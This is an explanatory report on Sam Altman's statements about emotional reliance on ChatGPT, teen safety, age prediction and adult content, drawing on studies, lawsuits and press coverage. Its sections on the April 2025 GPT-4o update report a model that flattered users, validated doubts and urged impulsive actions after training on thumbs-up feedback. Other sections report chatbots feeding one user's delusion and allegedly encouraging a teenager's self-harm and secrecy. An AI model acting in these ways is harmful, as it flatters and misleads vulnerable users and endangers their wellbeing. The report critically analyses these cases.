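# Sam Altman on emotional reliance on ChatGPT, teen safety and treating adults like adults

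## Background, and Altman's August 2025 statements on attachment to AI models

Sam Altman is the chief executive of OpenAI, the American company that makes ChatGPT. ChatGPT is a chatbot that answers typed or spoken messages using a large language model, a program trained on enormous amounts of text. OpenAI released it on November 30, 2022. It had 500 million weekly users by spring 2025, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, and VentureBeat reported 700 million that August.

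Students were among the first enthusiastic users of ChatGPT, and many people use it for essays, code and email. Many also confide in it. Altman told the podcaster Theo Von in the summer of 2025 that people, especially young people, use it as a therapist or life coach and discuss their relationship problems with it, according to Zee Business' *‘Bad and Dangerous’*. Joanne Jang of OpenAI wrote in *Some thoughts on human-AI relationships* that more and more users felt they were talking to "someone", that they thanked it, and that a few described it as alive. *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT* (Phang, Lampe et al., 2025) cites the conversational style and first-person language of such systems as reasons why people personify them.

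Throughout his statements, Altman worries about emotional reliance, which means depending on a chatbot for support or company so much that it may harm a person's wellbeing or other relationships.

### The sycophancy episode of April 2025

Sycophancy is a model's tendency to agree with and flatter the user instead of giving an accurate or useful answer. OpenAI had a very public case of it in April 2025 with GPT-4o, a model it had offered in ChatGPT since May 2024. An update that reached all users on April 25 made the model overly flattering. More seriously, by OpenAI's account, it was also "validating doubts, fueling anger, urging impulsive actions". The company changed the model's standing instructions on the night of April 27 and began restoring the older version the next day.

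OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains how this happened. In the reinforcement learning part of training, the model writes answers, reward signals score them, and high-scoring kinds of answer become more likely. The April update added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks. Users sometimes favor agreeable answers, and OpenAI's early assessment was that the new signal, together with other changes, weakened the main reward signal, which had kept flattery in check.

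Before launch, the new version did well in automated tests and in an A/B test, where the small number of users who tried it liked it. Some of the staff who try each model by hand thought it "felt" slightly off, but OpenAI launched it anyway because of the users' reaction. The launch checks did not include a test for sycophancy, and OpenAI's research on emotional reliance had not yet become part of them. So a few months before Altman's August post, the company had a clear example of users approving of a model that was bad for them.

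### Altman at the Federal Reserve, July 2025

In May 2025, at an event held by the venture-capital firm Sequoia, Altman said that young people "don't really make life decisions without asking ChatGPT what they should do." Just before that, Fortune (2025) reports, he called their elaborate ways of setting up the software "cool and impressive." He voiced no objection to their consulting ChatGPT this way.

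On July 22, 2025, Altman spoke at a banking conference of the Federal Reserve, the US central bank, where an audience member asked what kept him up at night. The Federal Reserve's *Transcript of Integrated Review of the Capital Framework for Large Banks Conference* (2025) records three fears. The first was that a hostile party might get superintelligence before anyone else, and the second was that humans might lose control of a system that resists them. The third was that, even without malice, models might become so embedded in society that people hand their decisions over to them without understanding the advice. His short-term example of the third fear was what OpenAI calls "emotional over-reliance", in which young people tell ChatGPT everything and do whatever it says. He called this "a really common thing with young people" and said that it "feels really bad to me".

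Altman gave no figures for "really common". His objection is unusual because it applies even when the advice is good. He said he would find it dangerous for people collectively to live as an AI tells them "even if ChatGPT gives way better advice than any human therapist". His long-term example was a US president who can do no better than follow a future ChatGPT's recommendation but cannot really understand it. In July he was worried about people surrendering their judgment, which has little to do with loneliness or delusion, although the company's label for it includes the word "emotional".

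### The GPT-5 launch and the return of GPT-4o

OpenAI launched GPT-5 on August 7, 2025. The same day, without warning, it removed GPT-4o and several other models from ChatGPT and moved all users to GPT-5. Software developers who paid for direct access could still use the old models.

Some complaints were about disrupted work. Daring Fireball's *OpenAI Brings Back Legacy ChatGPT 4o Model in Response to Outcry* (2025) quotes The Verge's reporting on one subscriber who had used different models for different jobs and asked what kind of company deletes a workflow overnight. Other complaints sounded like grief. A user who had thought of GPT-4o as a best friend wrote, "Now it's just gone, feels like someone died." In a Reddit post with 10,000 upvotes, quoted in Platformer's *Three big lessons from the GPT-5 backlash*, a user credited the model with getting them through anxiety and depression.

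OpenAI relented within about a day. On August 8 Altman posted that subscribers to the $20-a-month Plus plan could keep using GPT-4o, and that the company would watch usage while deciding how long to offer it (Willison, 2025). "ok, we hear you all on 4o," he wrote in a Reddit reply (reprinted in Fortune, 2026). People on the free plan did not get it back, and Windows Central's *It Makes Me Uneasy* pointed out that this left many vulnerable users without the model. OpenAI permanently removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT in February 2026.

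In *The GPT-4o Shock*, Naito (2025) tried to measure how much of the protest was attachment and how much was annoyance. Naito sorted 150 public posts from August 8 and 9, 74 in Japanese and 76 in English, into six categories. Posts counted as attachment if they described the model as a person-like partner or expressed hurt at losing its personality. 78% of the Japanese posts and 38% of the English ones met this definition. Only six of the 150 were mainly about performance. Naito attributes the gap between languages to culture, noting that Japanese writers described a lost relationship, while English-speaking writers also joked, protested and posted insults.

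These percentages describe posts and are almost no guide to ChatGPT's users at large. People who were indifferent to the change had no reason to post, the search terms selected for people who named GPT-4o, and over 90% of the sample came from X. Naito put ambiguous posts in whichever category had the stronger emotional tone, which raises the attachment count. The second coder was GPT-5, the model people were complaining about. Naito also made an arithmetic slip, reporting a Cohen's kappa of 0.82 between the two coders but also that they disagreed on 18% of posts. Kappa corrects for chance agreement, so it must be below the raw 82%; on the published category totals it would be nearer 0.7, which is still decent agreement. The study is good evidence that grief was a large part of the public reaction in those two days, but not of much more.

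### Altman's post, claim by claim

Altman set out his view in a long post on X on the night of August 10–11, describing it as his current thinking and "not yet an official" OpenAI position. Kellogg (2025) reproduces the post in full in *Bluesky Thread*.

Altman called people's attachment to AI models "different and stronger" than their attachment to earlier technology, and said that suddenly withdrawing models they depended on in their work had therefore been a mistake. He offered no comparison to support "stronger". John Gruber, who writes Daring Fireball, partly agreed. Some of the reactions seemed new to him, but he wondered how different they were from lonely people's addictions to video games. Users of the companion chatbot app Replika had already reacted with similar distress in 2023, when its makers changed its behavior.

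Altman also wrote that OpenAI had been tracking such attachment closely "for the past year or so". A November 2024 survey by Phang and colleagues had already found that ChatGPT users were sensitive to changes in the model's voice or personality, heavy users slightly more so. Somebody at OpenAI therefore knew of this sensitivity, but the company did not account for it in the launch plan. According to Platformer's *My dinner with Altman*, it assumed that nearly everyone would welcome an upgrade.

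Altman also wrote that most users can tell reality from fiction or role-play, "but a small percentage cannot", and that ChatGPT should not reinforce the delusions of someone in a fragile state. VentureBeat's coverage that week described Allan Brooks, a Canadian recruiter who spent 300 hours over 21 days in conversations that convinced him he had discovered a world-changing mathematical theory. He escaped the delusion by checking with Google's Gemini, a rival chatbot. PC Gamer's *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman says some folk are using AI* objected that Altman's aim requires a model that can identify fragile users. The objection is fair, since Brooks's chatbot praised his ideas as revolutionary for three weeks.

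Altman considered delusion the easy case, however, because it is clear what the model should do. Subtler cases worried him most. He considered use good if people get good advice, make progress toward their own goals and grow more satisfied with life over years, "even if they use and rely on ChatGPT a lot". He considered it bad if they think they feel better after talking but are "unknowingly nudged away from their longer term well-being (however they define it)", or if they want to use ChatGPT less and feel unable to.

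The first of these tests is hard to reconcile with what Altman had told the bankers three weeks earlier. In July he had treated heavy reliance as bad even when the advice was excellent, but the August post treated it as something to be proud of if life satisfaction rose. Later in the post he partly returned to his July view, writing that the prospect of billions of people trusting ChatGPT with their most important decisions "makes me uneasy", although it could also be great. He expected this to happen to some degree anyway, and thought society and OpenAI would have to make it "a big net positive".

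On August 14, Altman and other executives had dinner with about ten reporters in San Francisco. *Sam Altman, over bread rolls, explores life after GPT-5* (Zeff, 2025) reported that OpenAI believed less than 1% of users had an unhealthy relationship with ChatGPT. Altman told The Verge the figure was "way under 1 percent". Zeff wrote that this could still be tens of millions of people, but that is too high, since 1% of 700 million users is 7 million. Molla, writing for Sherwood News, calculated that a hypothetical 0.5% would be 3.5 million. Any such figure depends on what counts as unhealthy, and OpenAI did not publish its first estimates of users in distress until October.

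At the dinner, Altman also distinguished people who felt they had a relationship with ChatGPT from the hundreds of millions who had merely grown used to its validation, Barchart reported. His "under 1%" figure covers only the first group. If people can be nudged away from their own wellbeing without noticing, most of them would probably be in the second, much larger group, and Altman gave no figure for how many people in that group are affected. He said he felt no grief over GPT-4o himself: "I had not an ounce of that."

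### Who decides what a user really wants?

Altman calls his general principle "treat adult users like adults," by which he means giving them as much freedom as possible without causing harm or limiting the freedom of others. In the August post he added that this will sometimes include "pushing back on users to ensure they are getting what they really want."

An adult who asks for GPT-4o back has said what she wants. If she may really want something else, someone has to work out what that is. Altman leaves the definition of wellbeing to the user with the phrase "however they define it", but his word "unknowingly" implies that she may be unable to tell whether she is getting it. OpenAI would therefore be judging whether people are living up to their own standards. That position is coherent, and good teachers do something similar. But OpenAI, unlike most teachers, earns monthly fees from subscribers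 who might cancel if they came to see their habit as a problem.

A company could measure some of this without a theory of the good life. OpenAI can see whether a user's usage falls, and it could ask her whether she wants to cut down if she hasn't already said so. Life satisfaction over years is much harder to measure. ChatGPT was less than three years old when Altman wrote, and even a steady rise in someone's satisfaction would not show that ChatGPT had caused it.

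Altman said he was optimistic because OpenAI has better ways to measure this than earlier technologies had, since the product can talk to users about how they are doing with their short- and long-term goals. But the user he worries about most thinks she feels better, and would say so if asked. Relying on what users say is roughly how the April update got through. At the dinner, Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, described a different approach. OpenAI had drawn up a rubric with mental health experts to check that GPT-5 pushes back on unhealthy behavior. Grading the model's answers this way is useful and feasible, but it doesn't show what happens to the person afterward.

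### Does chatbot use cause emotional reliance?

Researchers can easily show that heavy users are more reliant, but they need an experiment to show that heavy use caused the reliance. The best-known experiment, by the MIT Media Lab and OpenAI, is less conclusive than its size suggests.

Fang, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use*, had 981 adults talk with GPT-4o for at least five minutes a day over 28 days. They randomly assigned each person to text, a neutral voice or a more expressive voice, and to personal, non-personal or freely chosen topics. After adjusting for starting levels, they found that people who spent more time per day finished the month with higher emotional dependence (a regression coefficient of 0.10), more problematic use (0.04) and more loneliness (0.03), and socialized less (−0.05). These effects are small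 on scales that run to four or five points. They are also correlations, because participants chose how long to talk, and loneliness could equally have led them to chat longer.

The factors the researchers assigned at random, chatbot format and conversation topic, had some surprising effects. After adjusting for time spent, people given a voice version ended up less dependent than people who typed. But voice users chose to talk longer, so this comparison adjusts for something the assignment itself had changed. Personal topics led to slightly more loneliness but less dependence than free conversation, which doesn't fit the idea that reliance begins with intimate talk. Everyone in the trial used a chatbot, so it cannot show how they would have fared without one. The average participant spent 5.3 minutes a day and the heaviest user about 28, while Allan Brooks averaged 14 hours a day.

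The companion study by Phang and colleagues provides evidence about extreme users, drawn mostly from people who used ChatGPT's voice mode. Automated classifiers searched over 3 million conversations for emotional cues, and 4,076 users answered a survey. A small number of users accounted for a disproportionate share of the emotional content, and only a minority, even among the heaviest users, regarded ChatGPT as a friend. This supports Altman's picture of a small group with intense attachments. The survey relied on volunteers, so the study can't show how large that group is among all users. OpenAI employees also led the work.

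The strongest causal evidence came at the end of 2025. *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (Kirk et al., 2025) reported randomized trials with 3,534 people over four weeks. The trials used steering vectors, which adjust a model's internal activity to turn a trait up or down, to vary how strongly the model sought a relationship with the user. People liked the relationship-seeking versions at first, then liked them less as the weeks went by, but their signs of attachment and their intention to seek AI companionship in future both grew. Four weeks of use brought no discernible benefit to psychosocial health. A developer's choice about a model's manner can therefore cause attachment, and people can come to want a chatbot more while enjoying it less, which closely resembles Altman's description of a user who would like to stop and can't.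 At the August dinner, a week after the launch, Turley said OpenAI was already making GPT-5 "warmer", though not sycophantic. In the trials, moderate settings produced the most attachment, so if ChatGPT follows the same pattern, keeping its warmth moderate would not protect users from becoming attached.

Four weeks is much shorter than the "years" in Altman's test. *Living with AI Companions* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 1,182 users of Character.AI, a service on which people talk to invented characters, and reached 439 of them again about 12 months later. Those who used the chatbots more intensively, for company or to confide in, tended to keep doing so. Sustained use was associated with lower wellbeing, mainly through less time spent with others in person. These indirect effects were tiny, between −0.02 and −0.03 in standardized units, and heavy use at the start had no direct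 association with wellbeing a year later. Nearly two-thirds of the original sample had dropped out. The study also measured later chatbot use, time with other people and later wellbeing in the same follow-up survey, so the results are equally consistent with chatbot use reducing time with friends and with people using chatbots after they had already lost touch with friends.

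## September 2025: safety first for teenagers, freedom and privacy for adults

On August 26, 2025, two weeks after Altman's post about attachment, Matthew and Maria Raine sued OpenAI and Altman over the death of their 16-year-old son, Adam. Adam, who used GPT-4o, had died by suicide in April. Three weeks later, Altman published his position on teenagers.

### The Raine case

The parents are suing for wrongful death, product liability and negligence, according to Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Hit With Suit From Family of Teen Who Died by Suicide* (2025). In *First Amended Complaint*, Raine and Raine say their son started using ChatGPT for schoolwork in September 2024 and within months confided in it more than in anyone else. They allege that it validated his most self-destructive thoughts, gave him information about suicide methods and discouraged him from letting his family find out. They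 blame deliberate design choices, including humanlike mannerisms, sycophancy, constant availability and a memory that stored intimate details.

The Raines also object to changes in the model's instructions. In 2022, they say, ChatGPT refused outright to discuss self-harm. In May 2024, five days before GPT-4o's launch, OpenAI told the model to let users who raised the subject "feel heard and understood" and never to "change or quit the conversation." The Raines call this contradictory because the model had to keep talking about self-harm without reinforcing it. In February 2025 OpenAI took the subject off its list of disallowed content and asked the model to take extra care instead. Adam went from a few dozen chats a day in January to more than 300 by April, and his parents connect the rise to the February change. The timing fits, but Adam's condition was getting worse, and he might have talked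 more under either rule.

The family accuses Altman of knowingly speeding up GPT-4o's launch and bypassing safety procedures to do so. Their lawyer, Jay Edelson, told Fortune (2025) that the trial would be about whether OpenAI and Altman "rushed a dangerous version of ChatGPT to market".

OpenAI responded in court on November 25, 2025, calling the death a tragedy but denying that ChatGPT had caused it, Claims Journal (2025) reported. The company said that the chatbot had directed Adam to seek help more than 100 times, and that he had told it he had had recurring suicidal thoughts for years before using it. Both sides' accounts could be accurate. A hundred referrals across thousands of chats reveal little about the rest of the conversation, and the chatbot could still have made long-standing suicidal thoughts worse. OpenAI complained that the family had quoted selectively and gave the court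 the full transcripts under seal, according to The Decoder, so outsiders cannot check whose excerpts are more representative.

No court has settled the question of cause. On February 3, 2026, a California judge joined the Raine case with eleven others, including one by Allan Brooks, the Canadian recruiter with the mathematical delusion (Superior Court of California, *Order Re*, 2026). OpenAI supported this and Matthew Raine opposed it. The judge also paused all twelve cases until another judge was appointed to run them together. In October 2026, Bernard and Hendrix (2026), in *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*, counted four more private suits likely to join the proceeding. Eight state attorneys general filed their own suits the same week.

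### Altman's interview with Tucker Carlson

Altman discussed the Raine case in an interview with the American commentator Tucker Carlson, which Roytburg (2025) covered on September 11 in *‘I haven’t had a good night of sleep since ChatGPT launched’*. He said OpenAI was considering calling the authorities when a minor talked seriously about suicide and the company could not reach the parents. He added that this was not a "final position" and that it would conflict with privacy.

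Altman also said that about 15,000 people a week die by suicide worldwide, and that if 10% of them use ChatGPT, some 1,500 a week may have talked to it and died anyway. "We probably didn't save their lives," he said. The World Health Organization puts the total at about 720,000 a year, or slightly under 14,000 a week, so his starting point was roughly right. The 10% is close to the share of the world's population that used ChatGPT at the time, so Altman was assuming that people who die by suicide use it about as much as everyone else. He was also assuming that those who use it bring up how they feel. His number is a rough estimate of how often ChatGPT might have had a chance to help, not of how often a better answer would have saved someone or how often ChatGPT did harm.

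Altman was more permissive about adults. He could imagine ChatGPT telling a terminally ill, suffering adult that assisted dying was "in their option space" where it is legal, although he thought ChatGPT should be neither for nor against it. Asked who decides such things, he described the Model Spec, OpenAI's published document on how its models should behave. He told Carlson that he and the board had the final say on it, and that "the person you should hold accountable is me."

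### The September post as an argument

On September 16, Altman (2025) wrote in *Teen safety, freedom, and privacy* that these three principles conflict and explained how OpenAI would handle the conflict.

Altman argued for privacy by comparing conversations with AI to those with a doctor or lawyer, which society gives special legal protection because it benefits when people can speak openly. He said people now tell AI similar things, so those conversations should have the same protection, and OpenAI was lobbying policymakers for it. He allowed exceptions for serious misuse, which automated systems would look for. Staff might review the gravest cases, such as threats to someone's life, plans to hurt others or a potential massive cyberattack.

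The analogy is partly reasonable, but doctors and lawyers also have licenses to lose, professional duties to the people they serve and liability for malpractice. Altman asked for the confidentiality without mentioning those duties. Law firms also don't usually run software that scans their clients' conversations for misuse.

Altman wrote that people should be able to use ChatGPT as they want "within very broad bounds of safety." For example, the model should not flirt much by default, but it should flirt with an adult who asks for it. A month later, he extended this principle, "treat adult users like adults," to erotica.

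Altman put safety ahead of privacy and freedom for teenagers, saying that the technology is new and powerful and that minors "need significant protection." The technology is just as new to adults, so his argument must depend on a difference between teenagers and adults that he did not specify. OpenAI's *Our approach to age prediction* (2026), published four months later, cites differences in how teenagers perceive risk, control impulses, respond to peers and regulate emotion. These are differences of degree that don't disappear at 18, so any cutoff will treat some mature 17-year-olds and some fragile 19-year-olds badly.

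Altman did not rank privacy against freedom for adults, but his ranking for teenagers affects adults too, because OpenAI can't identify teenagers without estimating everyone's age. He acknowledged some of the effect on adults, writing that asking for ID in some cases or countries would be "a privacy compromise for adults" but "a worthy tradeoff."

### One request from three users

A user might ask ChatGPT for help with a short story in which a character dies by suicide. Altman gave nearly the same example and called it difficult.

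If the user is a known adult, the model should help, but by default it should still not give instructions. It can write about the character's despair and the family's grief while leaving out anything that would work as a guide.

ChatGPT should refuse the same request from a user known to be 15, because Altman ruled out discussing suicide with teenagers "even in a creative writing setting." The reason for such a blunt rule is that, by OpenAI's account in court, Adam Raine got past some of ChatGPT's warnings by saying that his questions were about a fictional character. A student with an ordinary assignment on *Romeo and Juliet* could therefore be refused too. If a teenager seems to be having suicidal thoughts, OpenAI will try to contact her parents and, if it can't reach them and harm is imminent, the authorities. Altman had told Carlson days earlier that this was not final.

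How the model refuses also matters. Vaishnavi J, a former head of youth policy at Meta, now advises companies on youth safety and tests AI models for risks to young people. In *Teen Safety is the Price of Admission for OpenAI and Its Peers* (2025), she warned that a flat refusal can make a lonely teenager feel dismissed and look for comfort somewhere riskier. She preferred an empathetic reply that nudges the teenager toward people offline.

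If the software mistakes a 35-year-old novelist for a 16-year-old, it refuses her request as it did the 15-year-old's, and she has to prove her age to get her story. If she were in crisis herself, OpenAI would try to contact her parents under the rules as Altman wrote them. For known adults, he had said only that a threat to life might go to human review.

### How age prediction works

Age prediction software uses account and usage signals to estimate whether a user is under 18. Age verification requires users to prove their age with an identity document or through an outside checking service. ChatGPT uses prediction first and offers verification to adults who have been wrongly classified as under 18.

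According to OpenAI, the model uses signals such as account age, the times of day when someone is active, usage patterns over time and the user's stated age. OpenAI's *Age prediction in ChatGPT*, a help page current in November 2026, also lists the general topics a person talks about. The prediction can override the date of birth a user gave at sign-up.

If the model estimates that a user is probably a minor, or if OpenAI is unsure or lacks information, ChatGPT switches on the teenage protections. In January 2026 these reduced exposure to gore, dangerous viral challenges, depictions of self-harm, content promoting extreme dieting, and sexual, romantic or violent role play. Predictions can change, so a user who has had the adult version for months may lose it. The user then gets an email and a prompt to verify their age.

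An adult can then verify their age through Persona, an outside identity-checking company, which asks for a live selfie, a government ID or both, depending on the country. Persona deletes the images within seven days and never shares them with OpenAI, which receives only the person's date of birth or an age estimate. After a successful check, OpenAI stops predicting that user's age. Not every account can use verification, but OpenAI promises it to adults who lose access to the adult version because of an updated age prediction.

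OpenAI announced the general rollout on January 20, 2026, with the European Union to follow some weeks later. It gave no error rate.

Altman's rule of defaulting to the teenage version "if there is doubt" means more adults get that version by mistake. In a made-up example, 100,000 of a million accounts belong to minors and 900,000 to adults. The software gives each account a score for how young its user seems, and OpenAI picks the score above which an account gets the teenage version.

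| Illustrative cutoff | Minors caught | Minors missed | Adults misclassified |
|---|---|---|---|
| High: restrict only when fairly sure | 80,000 (80%) | 20,000 | 18,000 (2%) |
| Low: restrict when in doubt | 95,000 (95%) | 5,000 | 90,000 (10%) |

Lowering the cutoff catches 15,000 more minors but misclassifies 72,000 more adults, almost five for each extra minor. The minors missed at the high cutoff are those whose habits look most adult, so a cutoff low enough to catch them also catches many adults with similar habits. Adults also far outnumber minors, so even a small percentage of them is a lot of people. At the low cutoff, almost half of the restricted accounts belong to adults. Better software could reduce both kinds of error, but with any given version, OpenAI can reduce one only by increasing the other.

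Adults were complaining before the general rollout. In November, PiunikaWeb (2025) reported that free and paying users had unexpectedly received notices treating them as minors and requesting government ID. TechRadar's *ChatGPT’s new age-detection feature is misfiring* reported that more than a few adult subscribers were placed in the teenage version after January. "Great way to force people to upload selfies," one wrote on Reddit. Another threatened to cancel their subscription and delete their account if OpenAI asked for a selfie.

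Such complaints show that the errors happen, but not how often. They also cover only one kind of error, because a 15-year-old who gets the adult version by mistake is unlikely to report it.

### Parental controls

OpenAI's age prediction was not ready in September 2025. *Building towards age prediction* (2025), which OpenAI published the same day as Altman's post, called parental controls the most reliable tool for families in the meantime. These controls, which OpenAI launched at the end of September, are settings and alerts for parents whose accounts are linked to a teenager's.

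A parent links the accounts through an email invitation, and the teenager must be at least 13. The parent can then turn off features such as memory and chat history, set hours when ChatGPT is unavailable, and help determine how it responds under rules written for teenagers. Parents cannot read the conversations, but OpenAI notifies them if its systems detect that the teenager is in acute distress.

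The two posts of September 16 differ slightly on emergencies. Altman wrote that OpenAI "will contact the authorities" if harm is imminent and it can't reach the parents, while the companion post said only that it "may involve law enforcement".

### Objections and OpenAI's replies

Vaishnavi J praised OpenAI's candor about the conflict between safety and privacy but thought the company made it sound more inevitable than it is. She agreed that the two can conflict, since predicting age from behavior "edges closer to surveillance" and collecting less data can make predictions worse. But she listed methods that reduce the conflict, such as estimating age on the user's device or using cryptographic proofs, which let people show they are over 18 without revealing who they are. These methods would address much of the Reddit users' complaint about selfies. Someone would still have to check each person's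 age once, though, and adults who never got a proof would still depend on OpenAI's guess.

OpenAI responds to privacy concerns by saying that verification is a way to correct a wrong age estimate, that users can decline it and keep their accounts, and that the company never sees their documents. This does limit what OpenAI collects, but it is a weaker answer to adults who object to having their age guessed at all. They can stop the guessing only by verifying with Persona, if their account allows that, or by emailing an objection.

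Parental controls do nothing for a teenager whose account isn't linked to a parent's. Teenagers who hide their distress from their parents may be the least likely to accept an invitation to link accounts. OpenAI's answer was age prediction, which applies the content limits without involving a parent. But age prediction can't supply a parent's contact details, and neither September post explained how OpenAI would reach the parents of a teenager with an unlinked account.

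Advocates wanted more than this. Parker (2025) reported in *ChatGPT for teens is coming. Here's what to know* that Robbie Torney of Common Sense Media, a children's advocacy group, spoke at a Senate hearing hours after the September posts. He asked Congress to require robust age checks, limit minors' access to AI companions and mandate safety testing. The eight attorneys general who sued in October 2026 also accuse OpenAI of doing too little to identify children among its users, Bernard and Hendrix write. Adults misclassified as minors complain that the company checks too aggressively, but a looser cutoff would strengthen the states' case.

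OpenAI first announced parental controls on the day the Raines sued, according to Parker. ChatGPT had been public for almost three years when the controls launched. Vaishnavi J concluded that lawsuits and bad headlines had forced the company to act, and noted that Meta, YouTube, TikTok and others had already turned to age prediction. OpenAI said in August that recent "heartbreaking cases" weighed heavily on it, and in September that it had been expanding its talks with experts over the previous two weeks. It did not explain in either statement why it had launched a product open to 13-year-olds without such controls.

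The September plan also dealt with only part of what the Raines had alleged. Its content rules restrict what ChatGPT will discuss with a teenager, but she could stay within all of them and still spend hours a day confiding in it instead of her friends. The Raines' complaint is largely about features that encourage emotional reliance whatever the subject, and Vaishnavi J also singled out constant availability, persistent memory and agreeableness as product choices that companies should test. The ban on flirting with minors addresses one form of attachment, parents of linked teenagers can switch off memory, and ChatGPT already reminded all users to take breaks during long sessions. But although Altman had worried in August about people being nudged away from their own wellbeing without noticing, he did not mention reliance or sycophancy in the September post.

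## October 2025 to March 2026: erotica for verified adults announced, delayed and shelved

On October 14, 2025, four weeks after his post on teenagers, Altman announced on X two changes intended to treat adults like adults. ChatGPT would soon act more like a friend for anyone who wanted that, and in December it would start writing erotica for verified adults, a feature OpenAI never launched.

### The October 14 post

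Altman wrote that OpenAI had made ChatGPT "pretty restrictive" out of caution about mental health. This had made it "less useful/enjoyable to many users who had no mental health problems," as quoted in Axios' *OpenAI says yes to "erotica" for adult users*. He said the company had since managed to "mitigate the serious mental health issues" and had new tools, so it could "safely relax the restrictions in most cases." He didn't name the tools or give measurements, although the rest of the post depended on this claim.

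Fortune (2025) reported that Altman promised a new version of ChatGPT within weeks. It would let people choose its tone and personality and behave more like what they had liked about GPT-4o. It would act like a friend, but "only if you want it, not because we are usage-maxxing" (trying to maximize the time people spend on it). He said erotica would follow in December, once OpenAI had rolled out its age checks more fully.

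"Only if you want it" is a weak safeguard against the unnoticed harm that Altman had worried about in August, because people who ask ChatGPT to be a friend may be more likely than most to end up depending on it.

Earlier the same day, OpenAI had introduced its Expert Council on Well-Being and AI, eight outside researchers who would advise it on healthy use. Altman's announcement surprised and frustrated the company's staff, according to Wall Street Journal reporting summarized in The Decoder's *OpenAI's own wellbeing advisors warned against erotic mode*.

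### "Moral police" and the "sex bot avatar"

The businessman Mark Cuban quickly criticized the plan, doubting that OpenAI could keep minors out and predicting that parents would stop their children from using ChatGPT (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2025, *Sam Altman says OpenAI isn’t the ‘moral police of the world’*). He worried mainly about children forming emotional relationships with a chatbot without their parents' knowledge, and less about adults reading erotica.

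On October 15 Altman replied that the erotica point had drawn much more attention than he expected and was only one example of more freedom for adults. He wrote that OpenAI was "not the elected moral police of the world" and that society already draws similar boundaries, for example with R-rated movies. He said the rules for teenagers would stay and OpenAI would treat users in a mental health crisis very differently from everyone else. Futurism also quoted him as writing that the company was "not loosening any policies related to mental health".

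A day earlier he had said OpenAI would relax restrictions it had imposed because of mental health concerns. The two statements are compatible if OpenAI meant to lift the restrictions for most people and keep them for those in crisis. ChatGPT would then have to recognize who is in crisis, which is hard when someone seems cheerful or is deep in a role play. Critics worried most that ChatGPT, unlike a film, remembers its users and answers them, and the movie comparison leaves this out.

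Altman had sounded different in an August interview with the video journalist Cleo Abram. She asked him for a decision that was best for the world but not for winning. He said OpenAI could do many short-term things that would "juice growth or revenue" but conflict with its long-term goal of staying aligned with users. When she pressed him for an example, he thought for five seconds and said, "Well, we haven't put a sex bot avatar in ChatGPT yet." Abram said that would probably get people to spend time in the app, and he agreed that it apparently does, according to 404 Media's *OpenAI Catches Up to AI Market Reality*.

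Altman did not strictly break his word, because OpenAI was planning only text, not an avatar (an animated character), and because he had said "yet". But he had objected to the avatar because it would raise usage at users' expense, and he never explained why erotic conversation with a friendly chatbot would be different.

### Testing the claim of mitigation

OpenAI published its evidence on October 27, in *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025). It estimated how many users show signs of serious trouble in a given week and how much an October 3 update had improved ChatGPT's answers to them. It gave only percentages, so the head-counts below assume 800 million weekly users, the figure Altman had announced earlier that month.

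| Signs of | Share of weekly users | Implied number of people | Acceptable answers in automated tests, before and after | Undesired answers compared with GPT-4o, judged by clinicians |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 560,000 | 27% → 92% | 39% fewer |
| Suicidal planning or intent | 0.15% | 1.2 million | 77% → 91% | 52% fewer |
| Heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT | 0.15% | 1.2 million | 50% → 97% | 42% fewer |

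The groups overlap, so adding the rows would count some people twice. The estimates are also uncertain, as OpenAI acknowledged, because the conversations are so rare. If a detector wrongly flagged 3 of every 10,000 users, those errors would make up over two-fifths of the 0.07%. It could also miss people whose illness doesn't show in what they type. Still, the attachment figure fits Altman's remark in August that "way under 1 percent" of users had an unhealthy relationship with ChatGPT.

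OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (2025) compares the October version of GPT-5 with the August 15 version on automated tests graded by AI models, and the improvements look enormous. The new tests for reliance and mental health exaggerate progress because OpenAI deliberately built them around cases that its existing models handled badly. This is a sensible way to find faults, but a new model will usually beat an old one on the old one's failures, even if it has new failures elsewhere.

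Psychiatrists and psychologists recruited by OpenAI also compared the new model with GPT-4o, reviewing more than 1,800 answers. They found smaller gains, though the baseline was different. OpenAI did not say how often the clinicians judged GPT-4o's answers undesirable, so it is hard to estimate how often the new model still fails. For instance, if GPT-4o had given undesirable answers in half of the psychosis and mania cases, a 39% reduction would still leave them in about 30%. The clinicians agreed on 71–77% of answers, which is modest for a choice between "desirable" and "undesirable".

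OpenAI estimated that, in actual ChatGPT traffic, answers that didn't meet its own standards had become 65% less common in mental health and self-harm conversations and about 80% less common in conversations showing emotional reliance. The MIT lab that had run the earlier trial with OpenAI also found that the new model handled simulated mental health crises significantly better, according to a New York Times article on the MIT Media Lab's site.

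So Altman had good grounds for saying that ChatGPT's answers had improved, but much weaker grounds for concluding that OpenAI could safely relax the restrictions. Like the rubric Turley had described in August, all these tests graded answers and did not track users over time. They also tested the restricted ChatGPT, without the friend-like personalities and erotica Altman was about to add. OpenAI was only now adding emotional reliance to the standard safety tests for future models, six months after the sycophancy episode.

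### Steven Adler's criticism

Steven Adler, a former head of product safety at OpenAI, answered Altman in a New York Times essay, which DT Next republished as *Moral hazard*. In 2021, he writes, his team discovered that a customer's text adventure game built on OpenAI's models was producing a lot of sexual content, some of it involving children or violence. Sometimes the players started it and sometimes the model did. OpenAI prohibited erotic uses after months of debate. Adler says he and his colleagues were worried about how intensely users became attached to chatbots, especially users with mental health problems, and not about the erotica itself. They had no tools for managing these attachments safely, he says.

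Adler wanted OpenAI to prove that it had solved the problem, but he did not argue for a permanent ban. He thought the October figures fell short because the company published them "without comparison to rates from the past few months", as Deepfake Watch quoted him. He proposed regular public reports on mental health risks, perhaps every quarter, noting that YouTube, Meta and Reddit already publish such reports on other harms. He did not think OpenAI had earned the benefit of the doubt, since its checks before the April launch did not include a sycophancy test that would have cost less than $10 in computing power.

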